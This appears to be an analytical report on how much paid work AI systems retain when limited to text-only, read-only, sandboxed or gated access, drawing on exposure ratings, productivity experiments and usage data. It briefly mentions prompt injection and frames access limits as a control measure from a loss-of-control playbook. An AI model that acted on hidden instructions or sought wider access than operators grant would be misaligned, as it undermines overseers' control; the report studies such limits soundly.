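# How much economically valuable work AI can do through narrow, restricted interfaces

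## Five levels of access, and the claim under test

By itself, a language model only takes in text, images or files and returns text. AI products search the web, run programs or pay invoices through the scaffold, which is the software developers have put around the model. A tool call is a single request from the model to the scaffold, such as for a search or a command. Whoever sets up the scaffold chooses its tools, and so determines what the system can do in its surroundings. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) calls these possibilities affordances. It classes them as extrinsic, meaning that they depend on the setting and not on the model, so an operator can add or remove them without changing the model.

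Operators have good reason to remove some of an AI system's access. A system without access to email cannot send the wrong email, either by mistake or because a stranger hid instructions in a page it read (an attack known as prompt injection). The usual objection is that an AI confined to a narrow interface is useless, or at least loses to a rival's AI that has full use of a computer. How true this is depends on how much paid work a system can do under each kind of restriction, and on how much it costs to have people do the rest.

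### The levels

Suppose a consultancy owes a garden furniture maker a report on its market. Someone must write the report, look up competitors' prices, calculate a sales forecast, send the report to the client, and act on it by changing prices and moving the advertising budget. Each level of access lets the AI system take over one more of these jobs.

| Level | What the AI system can do | Its part in the market report | What people still do |
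|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Text-only access | Receive text or files and return text | Drafts the report from notes the consultant supplies | Find facts, run the numbers, send, act |
| 2. Read-only access | Also search and look things up, without changing anything | Finds competitors' prices and cites the pages | Run the numbers, send, act |
| 3. Sandbox access | Also run code and edit files on an isolated computer that cannot reach outside systems | Calculates the forecast, builds the spreadsheet and charts | Send, act |
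| 4. Gated access | Also change outside systems, but only through named tools with limits or human approval | Emails the report once the consultant approves | Approve, act |
| 5. Broad access | Use the open internet, credentials and a whole computer, with few checks on single actions | Logs in to the client's shop and advertising accounts and changes prices and budgets | Set the goal, look at the results |

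The deliverable, or finished product of the task, can be the same document at several levels of access. The levels differ in the number of hand-offs, the points at which a person must act on the AI's output or give the AI information. For example, a text-only model can work out a forecast, but the consultant has to run the spreadsheet that would confirm it.

The boundaries between levels are less sharp than a table suggests. Read-only access includes search, which sends out a query and brings back text that strangers wrote. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for its coding system Codex, therefore distinguishes live search from the default, which lowers the exposure to prompt injection by using an index of pages OpenAI has already collected. Both count as read-only access. Gates vary too. The network policy that *Running Codex safely* describes for OpenAI's internal use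 of Codex allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

The closest published match to these five levels is *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), which also has five levels but puts sandboxed code below read-only access to outside sources. The order matters little, because some systems can search but not compute and others the reverse, but an experiment that grants only one of these abilities has to be read with that in mind. The paper also divides the highest levels by how hard an action is to undo, so a pending case note sits below a submitted filing, whereas the highest levels in this report are divided by how tightly someone controls the action.

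The US standards agency, NIST, classifies AI tools on two dimensions in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which followed a workshop with about 140 experts. The first is the tool's permissions (read only, constrained write, write), and the second is whether its environment is trusted. An AI that researches the open web has read-only access in an untrusted environment. A coding agent in a company's own repository can write freely, and its environment is trusted. A single scale of five levels loses some of this information. For example, the coding agent falls between sandbox and gated access, and which it resembles more depends on whether its changes reach customers before a person looks at them.

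Developers have meanwhile been moving to higher levels of access. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents and estimated their use from downloads. Tools that modify something rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. This category includes both file editing and payments, so the figure covers every level from sandbox access upward and doesn't show how much of the growth was in broad access.

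### Access, autonomy and ability

Access describes what a system can read or act on, autonomy describes who chooses the steps, and ability describes how well the model performs them. In this report, an agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps and tool calls until a task is finished. An agent needs tools, so it can work at any level of access from read-only up.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) compare an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background, unattended, with one that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user what to do. The calculator agent has less access and more autonomy. They then take a single request, for help in understanding generative AI's economic impact in the United States, and change the user's role from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. The model, tools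 and computer stay the same throughout, so the agent's access does too. An operator plans the work and asks the agent for individual summaries and searches, while a consultant comments on the agent's plan and leaves the work to it.

Commercial products already control access and approval separately. Codex has a sandbox mode, which sets what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy, which sets when it must ask for permission. A user can combine read-only access with a policy of never asking, so that the agent works unsupervised but can't change anything.

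AI agents can do substantial work when they choose nearly all their own steps but can affect almost nothing outside the environment they run in. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, set 16 copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how the agents worked for two weeks in containers, with no internet access and no active human intervention, and picked their own next problems. For just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel. It still relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting up ordinary PCs, and the programs it generated ran inefficiently. Carlini put most of his effort into tests good enough to keep the agents on course.

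A system can also have broad access but little autonomy. Safin and Balta describe a "supertool" that can update official records and send formal notices, but a human operator triggers every step. In the market report example, such a system would hold the passwords to the client's shop but change each price only when the consultant told it to.

Ability is easier to separate from permission in principle, because we already do this with people. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the example of an employee who can do a job alone but must still get sign-off. They rate a system's capability on one scale and its allowed autonomy on another, and describe a data-engineering agent that ExxonMobil deliberately held below its rated capability. However, their autonomy scale combines autonomy with access. An agent at the second level of the autonomy scale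 may only advise, while one at the third may act under supervision, so moving up the scale changes both what the agent can touch and who decides.

That kind of bundling is common, and it makes much of the evidence hard to use. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which don't measure autonomy. Bundling also affects economic models. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, published by the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) compares a "Tool World" with an "Agent World" and finds the latter's economy about 3.6 times larger by 2045. But the tools in this model are narrow and assistive, while the agents are general, autonomous and able to replicate, and human population growth limits only the Tool World. Sytsma calls the resulting growth gap unsurprising for that reason. The 3.6 figure therefore doesn't measure how much output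 is lost by withholding passwords from a capable model.

A clean test of access would give the same model the same task and the same approval rules, and change only the tools. In data from real deployments, the tools will rarely be the only thing that changes. As Safin and Balta observe, people catch fewer errors when an agent runs with more autonomy, so careful operators narrow its access to compensate.

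### Three forms of the claim

People who say that restricting an AI system ruins it may mean different things, and evidence against one version of the claim may not count against another.

The broadest version of the claim is that restricted AI does almost nothing of value. Safin and Balta come close to it when they write that an agent too tightly constrained "offers negligible practical benefit". In their example of an unpromising use, a person supplies a document's text, receives a plain-language summary and moves it by hand into another system. This is text-only access. The study they cite for the remark dates from 2020, before today's language models. To refute a claim this broad, it would be enough to find one large class of paid work in which text-only AI leaves people clearly better off, even after they check its output and copy everything by hand. The claim holds only if checking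 and copying cancel the gain in nearly all work.

A more careful version of the claim accepts that restricted AI is valuable but says it is not valuable enough to compete with unrestricted AI. Gwern argues this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, and *Aren’t AIs just tools?* adds that AI companies build agents because customers want them. Evidence against this version would include small gaps in cost and speed between restricted and unrestricted use of the same model, on work that firms sell. Successful firms that keep their restrictions under commercial pressure would also be evidence against it. OpenAI's internal network policy is one such case, though it concerns gated access and is not evidence about text-only use. There is probably no universal threshold, since a 10% cost disadvantage could put a firm out of business in one trade and make little difference in another.

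The mildest version of the claim is that restricted AI loses only certain kinds of task, mainly those that change something in an outside system, and keeps most of its value elsewhere. Evidence that removing tools hurts writing, analysis and transactions about equally would weaken this claim, because the loss would then not be confined to certain kinds of task. So would evidence that the lost tasks make up most of what employers pay for. If this version is right, restricted AI is valuable but may still be too weak to compete in industries that depend on the lost tasks, such as payments.

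Each of these claims also needs to specify the level of access, because "restricted" covers both a chat window and an agent that can issue refunds up to a limit. A claim that holds for the chat window may fail for the agent.

### Retained value

To compare levels we need a quantity that counts what the restriction costs and what it saves. Retained value is the net value produced at a restricted level, as a share of the net value produced with broad access, for the same model and the same tasks:

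retained value = (net value at the restricted level) ÷ (net value with broad access)

net value = value of the deliverables − hand-off time − checking time − expected losses from errors or misuse

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) also reports a "net value" for AI work, on 220 professional tasks, but it deducts only the cost of running the system. For the model GLM 5.2, this lowers the average value per task from $74.19 to $72.27. A running cost of under $2 is small enough to leave out of the arithmetic below, but the cost of human time is not.

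Their tasks come from *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, which includes the missing human time in its speed estimates. Each estimate is the sum of the model's working time, an expert's time to review the output, and the time to do the job by hand multiplied by the chance that the output fails. On average, an expert needs 404 minutes to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review an attempt. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares OpenAI's announcement, which described work roughly 100 times faster than an expert's, with the speedup for GPT-5 after review and repair, which was 1.12 to 1.39 times. Newer models need fewer repairs, but as long as an expert spends that long reviewing every output, the speedup can't exceed about 3.6 times, however good the model is.

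Skipping review saves time at first but leaves errors to deal with later. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts it because it looks good and finishes in six, saving another 28 minutes but with an expected loss of time later from the two errors. Lijo calculates the net saving per task as the time saved minus the extra error rate multiplied by the time each error takes to fix. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but adds three errors per hundred tasks therefore saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

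A hypothetical firm uses AI for a memo, a bug fix and 100 customer refunds. With text-only access, employees have to copy code between the AI and their codebase and enter each refund themselves. With broad access they do neither, but the firm runs a greater risk that something goes wrong without anyone noticing.

| Task (invented figures) | Access | Value of deliverable | Hand-offs | Checking | Expected losses | Net value |
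|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo | Text-only | $330 | $10 | $30 | $0 | $290 |
| Memo | Broad | $330 | $0 | $30 | $5 | $295 |
| Bug fix | Text-only | $400 | $100 | $45 | $5 | $250 |
| Bug fix | Broad | $400 | $0 | $40 | $10 | $350 |
| 100 refunds | Text-only | $400 | $250 | $40 | $10 | $100 |
| 100 refunds | Broad | $400 | $0 | $20 | $30 | $350 |

The text-only total is $640 and the broad total is $995, so retained value is about 64%. The refunds account for $250 of the $355 lost. The memo retains 98% of its value, the bug fix 71% and the refunds 29%.

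The 64% therefore applies only to this mix of work. A firm that writes ten memos for every bug fix and batch of refunds would retain 89%. The ratio also depends on what the work would cost without the AI. Zeinali and colleagues found that the value per unit of energy they credited to GLM 5.2 fell by 70% when they compared it with experts using AI rather than with experts working alone. In the invented example, if a cheaper alternative took $100 off the value of each deliverable, the same hand-offs would use up a larger share of what remained. The text-only refunds would net nothing, and overall retained value would drop to 49%.

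Greater risk from broad access raises retained value. Suppose that broad access led to a $28,000 fraud in one refund batch in a hundred, and that no other losses were expected. The expected loss per batch would be $280 instead of $30, and the refunds would net $100 at either level of access. If the risk were any larger, retained value on the refunds would exceed 100%, and the firm would earn more by keeping the AI away from the payment system.

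## How much work falls within reach at each level

The 64% in the invented example depended on how much of the firm's work was memos and how much was refunds. Economists have come closest to measuring that mix for a whole economy in studies of exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up substantially. Most of these estimates start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in about a thousand occupations. Researchers rate whether AI would help with each task, then add up the ratings by occupation.

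### The 2023 estimate

The best-known ratings come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, which appeared in *Science* the following year. Raters imagined a worker of average skill who had a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model, and gave each task one of these labels:

- **No exposure (E0):** the model would not halve the time the task takes at equal quality.
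- **Direct exposure (E1):** the model alone, used through a chat window, would at least halve the time.
- **Exposure with added software (E2):** the model alone would not halve the time, but software that someone could build on top of it would.

Tasks that depended on handling images had their own label, E3, which the analysis merged with E2. "Equal quality" meant that whoever received the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Since the ratings concern the worker's total time on a task, they should already account for the minutes spent copying text in and out of the chat window.

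Human raters rated 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and GPT-4, which rated the tasks separately, put the figure at 14%. Including tasks that needed more software raised the total to 47% in the human ratings and 56% in GPT-4's. The difference is larger when measured by worker. By the human ratings, 3% of US workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the model alone, compared with 49% when tasks that needed more software were included.

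These estimates are informed guesses, and nobody timed anyone doing the work. The human raters were the researchers and annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, so they were judging many jobs they had never done. The human raters and GPT-4 reached nearly the same total for direct exposure, but they often chose different tasks. They agreed on direct exposure 81% of the time, and would have agreed about 75% of the time if each had picked about 15% of tasks at random.

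### What "added software" included

The raters had in mind a model that could take in only 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing about the past year, so "added software" covered anything that would get around those limits, along with much else. The ratio of the smaller figure to the larger, which is between a quarter and a third, therefore doesn't show how much of the value text-only AI keeps. The table lists examples from the rubric with the lowest level of access at which a current model could do each one.

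| Example of "added software" in 2023 | Lowest sufficient level now |
|---|---|
| Summarise a document longer than 2,000 words | Text-only |
| Grade a class's essays against the teacher's criteria | Text-only |
| Read the text in a PDF | Text-only |
| Summarise the news from facts on the internet | Read-only |
| Search an organisation's own documents | Read-only |
| Book a table at a restaurant | Gated |

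Long documents, essays and PDFs needed extra software in 2023 because the model was limited. Better models now handle them as plain input, with no new access. So part of the gap between 15% and 47–56% was a gap in ability, and some of it has since closed. The rest of the gap covers tasks ranging from searching the web to making a booking in someone's name, and the totals don't show how much each kind of task contributes. Hardly any of the examples involve sandboxes. Writing code was already in the direct class, with the worker running the code.

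The percentages also count tasks regardless of how much anyone pays for them. Because of the threshold, a task that the model alone would speed up by 40% does not count as directly exposed, though an employer would still value the speedup.

### Newer estimates

Repeating the exercise with newer models has not produced a stable replacement. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which Yin and co-authors gave the 2023 rubric to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. The models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work. This spread makes any single percentage, including the original 15%, hard to take at face value.

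*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) changed both the raters and the rubric. Seven openly available models rated 18,796 tasks. The new rubric described an up-to-date system that can plan, browse the public web and work in ordinary office programs through the worker's own accounts. A task counted as needing something extra only if it required custom software, deeper links to company systems or internal data. The raters also saw recent news and research about each task and had to identify its most time-consuming part. The share of tasks needing something extra fell from 41.4% under GPT-4's 2023 labels to between 12% and 24%, depending on which model rated them.

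Some of those tasks moved up to direct exposure, but many must have moved down to none, because the average score fell slightly. Mouchel and colleagues adjusted one version of the index to match actual use of Claude, Anthropic's model. On that version, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.89 for market research analysts and fell from 0.96 to 0.21 for court reporters. The next table uses the unadjusted version to count US workers in occupations that score above 0.5, and shows how the count changes with the credit given to tasks that need something extra.

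| Credit for tasks that need more software | Workers, 2023 labels | Workers, 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

Giving full credit instead of none multiplies the number of exposed workers by more than 13 under the 2023 labels and by 3.5 under the 2026 labels. Exposure now seems to depend much less on software that nobody has built yet. But the new direct class is harder to use than the old one for questions about access, because it groups a chat window, a web search and an agent working inside someone's email account together.

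*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate closer to text-only access. The study simulated workers using a chatbot on each task and recorded the steps, how long each step normally takes and how much time the chatbot would save. In 47% of US occupations, the chatbot saved substantial time on at least half the tasks. Eloundou's human raters had judged that only 2.3% of occupations would pass the halfway mark with the model alone, and 47.3% with added software. If the two studies were comparable, a chatbot in 2026 would reach about as many occupations as a 2023 chatbot with all its imagined software.

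These estimates are only roughly comparable. "Substantial" time savings need not mean halving the time, and a simulated worker may be more patient with a chatbot than a real one. Still, the direction is plausible given how many of the 2023 software examples now need only text. Leaving aside limits such as physical work, Wan and colleagues found that the main obstacles to further savings were privacy and proprietary systems. Both concern what the AI may see and use, so more access would help.

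### What workers use AI for

Exposure is a prediction about what AI could do, while *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports what workers say they use it for. The national survey reached about 5,000 US adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Employed respondents saw the ten most important tasks for their occupation, ticked the ones they perform, and marked those for which they regularly use generative AI.

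By May 2026, 45% of workers used AI for their jobs. Adoption was highest for reading documents for technical information (61% of the workers who do that task), preparing research reports (61%) and designing integrated computer systems (60%). Nobody in the sample used AI to drive trucks, collect biological specimens from patients or arrange deliveries. Arranging deliveries is office work, but it would require an AI to deal with an outside party. Bick and colleagues call the pattern "widespread but shallow" because four in five occupations have adoption above 20%, but no task has adoption above 70%.

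In the 2023 ratings, direct exposure explains only 6.5% of the variation in AI use between tasks, while the rating that includes added software explains 44%. The label for direct exposure excluded any document over 2,000 words, and reading documents is now the top use, so this gap may not mean that AI becomes useful only once it has tools. The survey doesn't record which tools people's AI had, so it can't separate the effect of better models from that of wider access.

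Low use is weak evidence that AI can't do a task. The task accounts for about 11% of the variation in whether workers use AI for it, while the task and the worker together account for 44%. Some people use AI for most of their work, while others with the same duties don't use it at all. Bick and colleagues find signs that experience with AI on one task carries over to others. If so, use will probably deepen even if neither models nor access improve.

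AI use in clerical jobs falls furthest below prediction. The software-inclusive ratings imply that 61% of customer service representatives and 54% of receptionists would use AI at work, but only 30% and 8% do. Bick and colleagues suggest confidential data, compliance rules and standardised workflows as reasons, along with weaker technical skills or incentives. Several of these restrict access in practice. For example, a receptionist whose employer forbids pasting patient details into a chatbot lacks even useful text-only access.

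In March 2026 Anthropic compared the same 2023 ratings with its own records of how people use Claude. Its measure, observed exposure, counts a task if, according to the ratings, AI could speed it up and if people use Claude for it often enough at work. Fully automated use counts in full and assistance counts half. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Legal constraints, software requirements, the need for human checks and slow adoption could all contribute to the gap. People may also do the work with another company's AI. Mistakes in the 2023 ratings affect the measure too. Mouchel and colleagues point out that a task GPT-4 labelled unexposed in 2023 can never count as observed, however often people use Claude for it.

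Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users that spring. Their estimates of the share of their tasks that AI could do entirely on its own were higher than observed exposure but lower than theoretical exposure. The respondents used Claude regularly, and about 30% worked in computing, compared with 4% of US employees, so their estimates are probably too high for the workforce as a whole.

In the usage data, 68% of Claude use fell on tasks that the 2023 ratings classed as feasible for a model alone, but this figure should be discounted as evidence for text-only access. People doing those tasks may have used Claude with search or code tools, and the label applies to the task regardless of the tools used. Chat logs also exaggerate generic activities. In comparable data from OpenAI, more than 15% of chats were classified as editing written materials, a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations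 employing 2.4% of workers. Bick and colleagues explain that a lawyer polishing a brief and a scientist polishing a paper can both be classified this way, because the classifier has no information about their jobs. A model could already edit text alone in 2023, so this error probably inflates the 68%.

Customer service shows how much the choice of measure matters. It is among the most over-predicted occupations in the workers' survey but ranks second in observed exposure in the Anthropic data, behind computer programming. Customer service usage in that data increasingly comes through the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. A representative whose employer runs an automated help desk may never open a chatbot, and would truthfully report not using one.

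### Work that no interface reaches

In the 2023 ratings, between 44% and 53% of tasks had no exposure even after adding software. Physical and in-person tasks make up at most that share, because the unexposed tasks also include desk tasks on which AI would save less than half the time. The rubric also classed tasks with a high degree of human interaction, such as in-person demonstrations, as unexposed. With software included, human raters considered 15% of tasks exposed in jobs that require no formal educational credential, compared with 70% in jobs that typically require a bachelor's degree.

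Counting people gives a lower figure. In the Anthropic data, 30% of US workers are in occupations with no measurable Claude use, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards and dishwashers. Mostly physical jobs can still include some non-physical work, and 11% of the maids and housekeepers in the workers' survey said they use generative AI at work.

Tasks that software can't do don't count against restricting AI, because broad access wouldn't help with them. An agent with every password in a hotel still can't clean a room, so cleaning adds nothing to the value AI produces with or without broad access. Retained value concerns only the other half or so of tasks, where software can do something.

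### Two occupations, task by task

Exposure ratings don't show which level of access a task needs, but the task lists behind them can give some idea. O\*NET OnLine lists 13 tasks for customer service representatives, an occupation with 2.8 million US employees in 2024 and median pay of $44,770 in 2025. It lists 17 for software developers, and the entries below divide up three that Wan and colleagues quote.

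The sorting is this report's own judgement. A task's "lowest sufficient level" is the least access a capable AI system would need to finish it without a hand-off partway through, given the files a colleague would normally supply.

| Occupation | Task | Lowest sufficient level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Decide whether an insurance policy covers a loss | Text-only | The policy and the claim are documents |
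| Customer service | Recommend changes that would prevent complaints | Text-only | A file of past complaints is enough |
| Customer service | Investigate whether a complaint is valid | Read-only | Needs account records and sometimes outside facts, such as the weather behind a high utility bill |
| Customer service | Check that a colleague fixed the problem | Read-only | Needs a look at the account |
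| Customer service | Log what the customer said and what happened next | Gated | Writes to company records |
| Customer service | Refund money or adjust a bill | Gated | Changes the account |
| Software | Judge whether a design would meet users' needs | Text-only | The requirements are documents |
| Software | Write documentation | Read-only | Needs to look through the code |
| Software | Write and test a program | Sandbox | Needs to run it |
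| Software | Fix errors in existing software | Sandbox | Needs to reproduce the error and test the repair |
| Software | Make software run faster | Sandbox | Needs to measure speed before and after |
| Software | Adapt software to new hardware | Sandbox | Works if a simulator exists; otherwise someone must test the device |

By the same standard, eight of the 13 customer service tasks need gated access, because they involve contacting customers, taking money or changing records. Most of the developer tasks need no more than a sandbox, and a person can then decide whether to release the result. Someone else could reasonably place several tasks a level higher or lower. For instance, a developer might want a prototype before judging a design, which would make that task sandbox work.

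No entry on the list requires broad access, since a company could in principle provide a named tool for every action. But if a company's old billing system has no tool for issuing refunds, the only way to let an AI issue one may be to give it an employee's login. A better billing system would remove that need for broad access.

Finishing a task also requires a higher level of access than helping with it. A text-only model can't refund a customer, but it can read the complaint, check it against the refund policy and draft the reply, leaving the representative to issue the refund. Whether that halves the time the task takes depends on how much of the time was spent on that last step.

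Adoption in the two occupations fits this sorting. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 79% of software developers use generative AI at work, compared with 30% of customer service representatives. But developers also tend to have more technical skill and more freedom to choose their tools, so we can't attribute the difference to access alone.

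## Text only: writing, advice and proofs

A translation, a speech, an explanation of a contract or a mathematical proof is finished once the text is right, and nobody has to run a program or log in to a system. A model with text-only access can produce all of these if someone gives it the source material and checks the result.

Other text is useful only when someone acts on it. A suggested reply doesn't help a customer until an employee sends it, and a marketing plan doesn't increase sales until someone carries it out. But many people make a living by producing this kind of text. A consultant is paid for a plan whether or not the client follows it, and clients already had to carry out such plans themselves before AI, so restricting a model to text adds no extra step for them.

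### The first experiments

The first version of ChatGPT could neither search nor run code, so early experiments with it are good evidence about text-only access. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, paid 453 college-educated professionals to write press releases, short reports, delicate emails and similar pieces suited to their occupations. Each person did two tasks, and a random half got ChatGPT for the second. Using it cut time per task by 40%, and graders rated the results 18% higher in quality. People who had done badly on the first task gained the most.

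The tasks took only 20 to 30 minutes and needed no knowledge of a particular employer or customer. Noy and Zhang acknowledged that this probably made ChatGPT look more useful than it would be in an ordinary job.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,179 customer support staff at a software company. The company gradually introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, so the researchers could compare staff who had it with those still waiting. The assistant read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the employee could send, edit or ignore. Staff with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour. Novices and low-skilled workers improved by 34%, while the most experienced barely improved, probably because the suggestions passed on habits that the best workers already had.

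So a model can add a good deal to customer service even though finishing most of the tasks requires gated access. The assistant had an advantage over an ordinary chat window because the company's software sent it the conversation automatically, so nobody had to copy it in. It also sometimes linked to internal documents, which made it slightly more than a text-only system.

Text-only AI can also make work worse. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked with or without GPT-4. On a set of 18 tasks about inventing and launching a new product, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better. Another task asked which of a company's brands deserved investment. The spreadsheet figures suggested the wrong answer,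 and consultants could discover this only by reading the interview notes carefully. About 84% of the consultants without GPT-4 got it right, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to.

The researchers chose the brand task because they expected GPT-4 to fail it, so the experiment doesn't show how often such failures happen in practice. But it shows that even well-paid professionals with all the evidence in front of them may not catch these failures when they check. A newer model might well solve the same case with no extra access.

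All three experiments compare people who have AI with people who don't. They show that restricted AI has more than negligible value, at least for writing and support. None compares text-only access with broader access, so they don't show how much more the same people would have gained if the model could also have searched or sent the emails.

### Grades from experienced workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that covers newer models and nearly the whole range of US occupations. The researchers kept the O\*NET tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time. They turned 6,648 of these into about 12,000 concrete assignments and had 41 models attempt them. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and the model had to answer in at most 700 words. People with experience of the work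 then gave more than 60,000 ratings, from 1 to 9, of how a manager would view the answers.

The raters considered 60% of answers usable without edits. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. These averages include small and outdated models. The best models of mid-2024 reached 60% on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and those of autumn 2025 passed 70%. If progress has continued at the same rate, the best current models should reach about 80%.

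| Job family | Answers usable without edits | Average time by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Education | 61.0% | 7.5 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |

The last row covers only the written part of a mechanic's job, because the study left out purely physical work.

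The time saved is smaller than these percentages suggest, because workers have to review each answer to find out whether it is usable. Suppose a task takes 90 minutes by hand, reviewing the model's attempt takes 15, and the worker starts again by hand whenever the attempt fails. With a 60% success rate, the task takes 15 + 0.4 × 90 = 51 minutes on average. At 80%, it takes 33. The review time is invented, and the calculation is slightly too pessimistic because workers could edit many of the failed answers instead of starting again.

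Success rates fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when tasks took a person ten times as long. This suggests that a model without tools can do some tasks that take a day, as well as quick emails. But by autumn 2025 even the best models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less.

The design probably favours the models by giving them all the relevant facts, which real assignments rarely do. Mertens and colleagues warn that supplying those facts may be difficult, costly or restricted by regulation. They also had to leave out tasks that depend on opening files, using other software or going back and forth with colleagues. The 700-word limit probably handicaps the models, since an answer that short can't be a full legal brief, but it may not have mattered much, as 84% of answers stayed below 600 words.

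### What people take away from a chat

For its June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic classified conversations with Claude by their main output. Explanations were the most common, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Written deliverables made up about a third of conversations, conversational outputs another third, and code and technical work about a sixth. The data combine ordinary chats with Cowork, a product in which Claude can work on a user's files, so not all of these outputs came from text-only use. Still, a text-only model could produce most of them if given the right material.

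Much of this output isn't paid work. About 35% of conversations are personal on weekdays and nearly half are at weekends, and more than 80% of the guidance is for personal use. Of the work conversations, 20% produce documents and reports, 9% explanations, 7% email drafts and 6% analyses or summaries. Marketing content and blog posts are mostly for work, while translation is split about evenly between work and personal use.

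These shares count conversations, but some conversations are worth far more than others. Anthropic finds that Claude generally processes and writes more text in conversations about tasks from better-paid occupations. A typical explanation at work uses about a fifth as much text as the median work conversation, while building an app uses more than three times as much as the median. Explanations may therefore account for a smaller share of the value than of the conversations. But length is a poor guide to the value of advice. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as much text. A pharmacist who asks whether two drugs interact may need only a one-line answer.

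### Proofs

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, the text can be the whole product even when the work is extremely hard. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero. The method taught in algorithms classes takes time proportional to *n*². A related problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every pair of *n* points in a network, and the classical methods take time proportional to *n*³. For decades nobody could lower either exponent, and researchers came to assume that it was impossible. They used this assumption as evidence that many other problems were hard too.

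In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both assumptions with an algorithm that Claude discovered. The running-time exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP.

The algorithm multiplies two matrices, or tables of numbers, when only some entries of the answer are needed. The first table has *N* rows and *D* columns, where *D* is much smaller than *N*, and the second has *D* rows and *N* columns. Their product has *N*² entries, and the algorithm has to find at most *N*²/√*D* of them. Computing those entries one at a time takes about *N*²√*D* steps, and computing the whole product takes about *N*² steps with the best known methods. Claude started from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which breaks the product into smaller and smaller pieces until only simple multiplications remain. Claude's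 version skips every multiplication that no wanted entry uses. Many wanted entries share the same multiplications, so the total drops to about *N*²/*D*^0.063 steps. Earlier researchers had shown how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into problems of this kind.

Nobody will run this algorithm to save time. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would save less than 2%, and the fixed overhead, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous", would far outweigh that saving. The result is valuable because it overturns a belief that a large field had relied on, and because existing conversions turn it into faster algorithms for dozens of other problems. This work is hard to price, but it is highly skilled, and the finished product is a document.

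An Anthropic employee asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depended on a related problem being hard. The model found the algorithm instead. It wrote 16 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) with no human input during the session. Alman and Vassilevska Williams don't list the tools the model had, so the session can't be counted as text-only work.

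Anthropic then gave the algorithm to the two computer scientists, who simplified it and explained it for readers outside their specialty. They replaced one of Claude's steps with conversions that other researchers had published, and removed the algorithm's dependence on random choices. They also developed a version that answers queries arriving one at a time, and used it to refute three further conjectures. Claude helped with the writing and with checking details. After they finished the paper, an internal Anthropic model verified its main results in Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. Running Lean requires at least a sandbox, or a person to copy the proof into Lean.

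Other specialists were able to build on the published text quickly. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to speed up the versions of the problem with four or more numbers. Six weeks later, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, did so for every odd count of numbers and also found a different algorithm for 3SUM itself.

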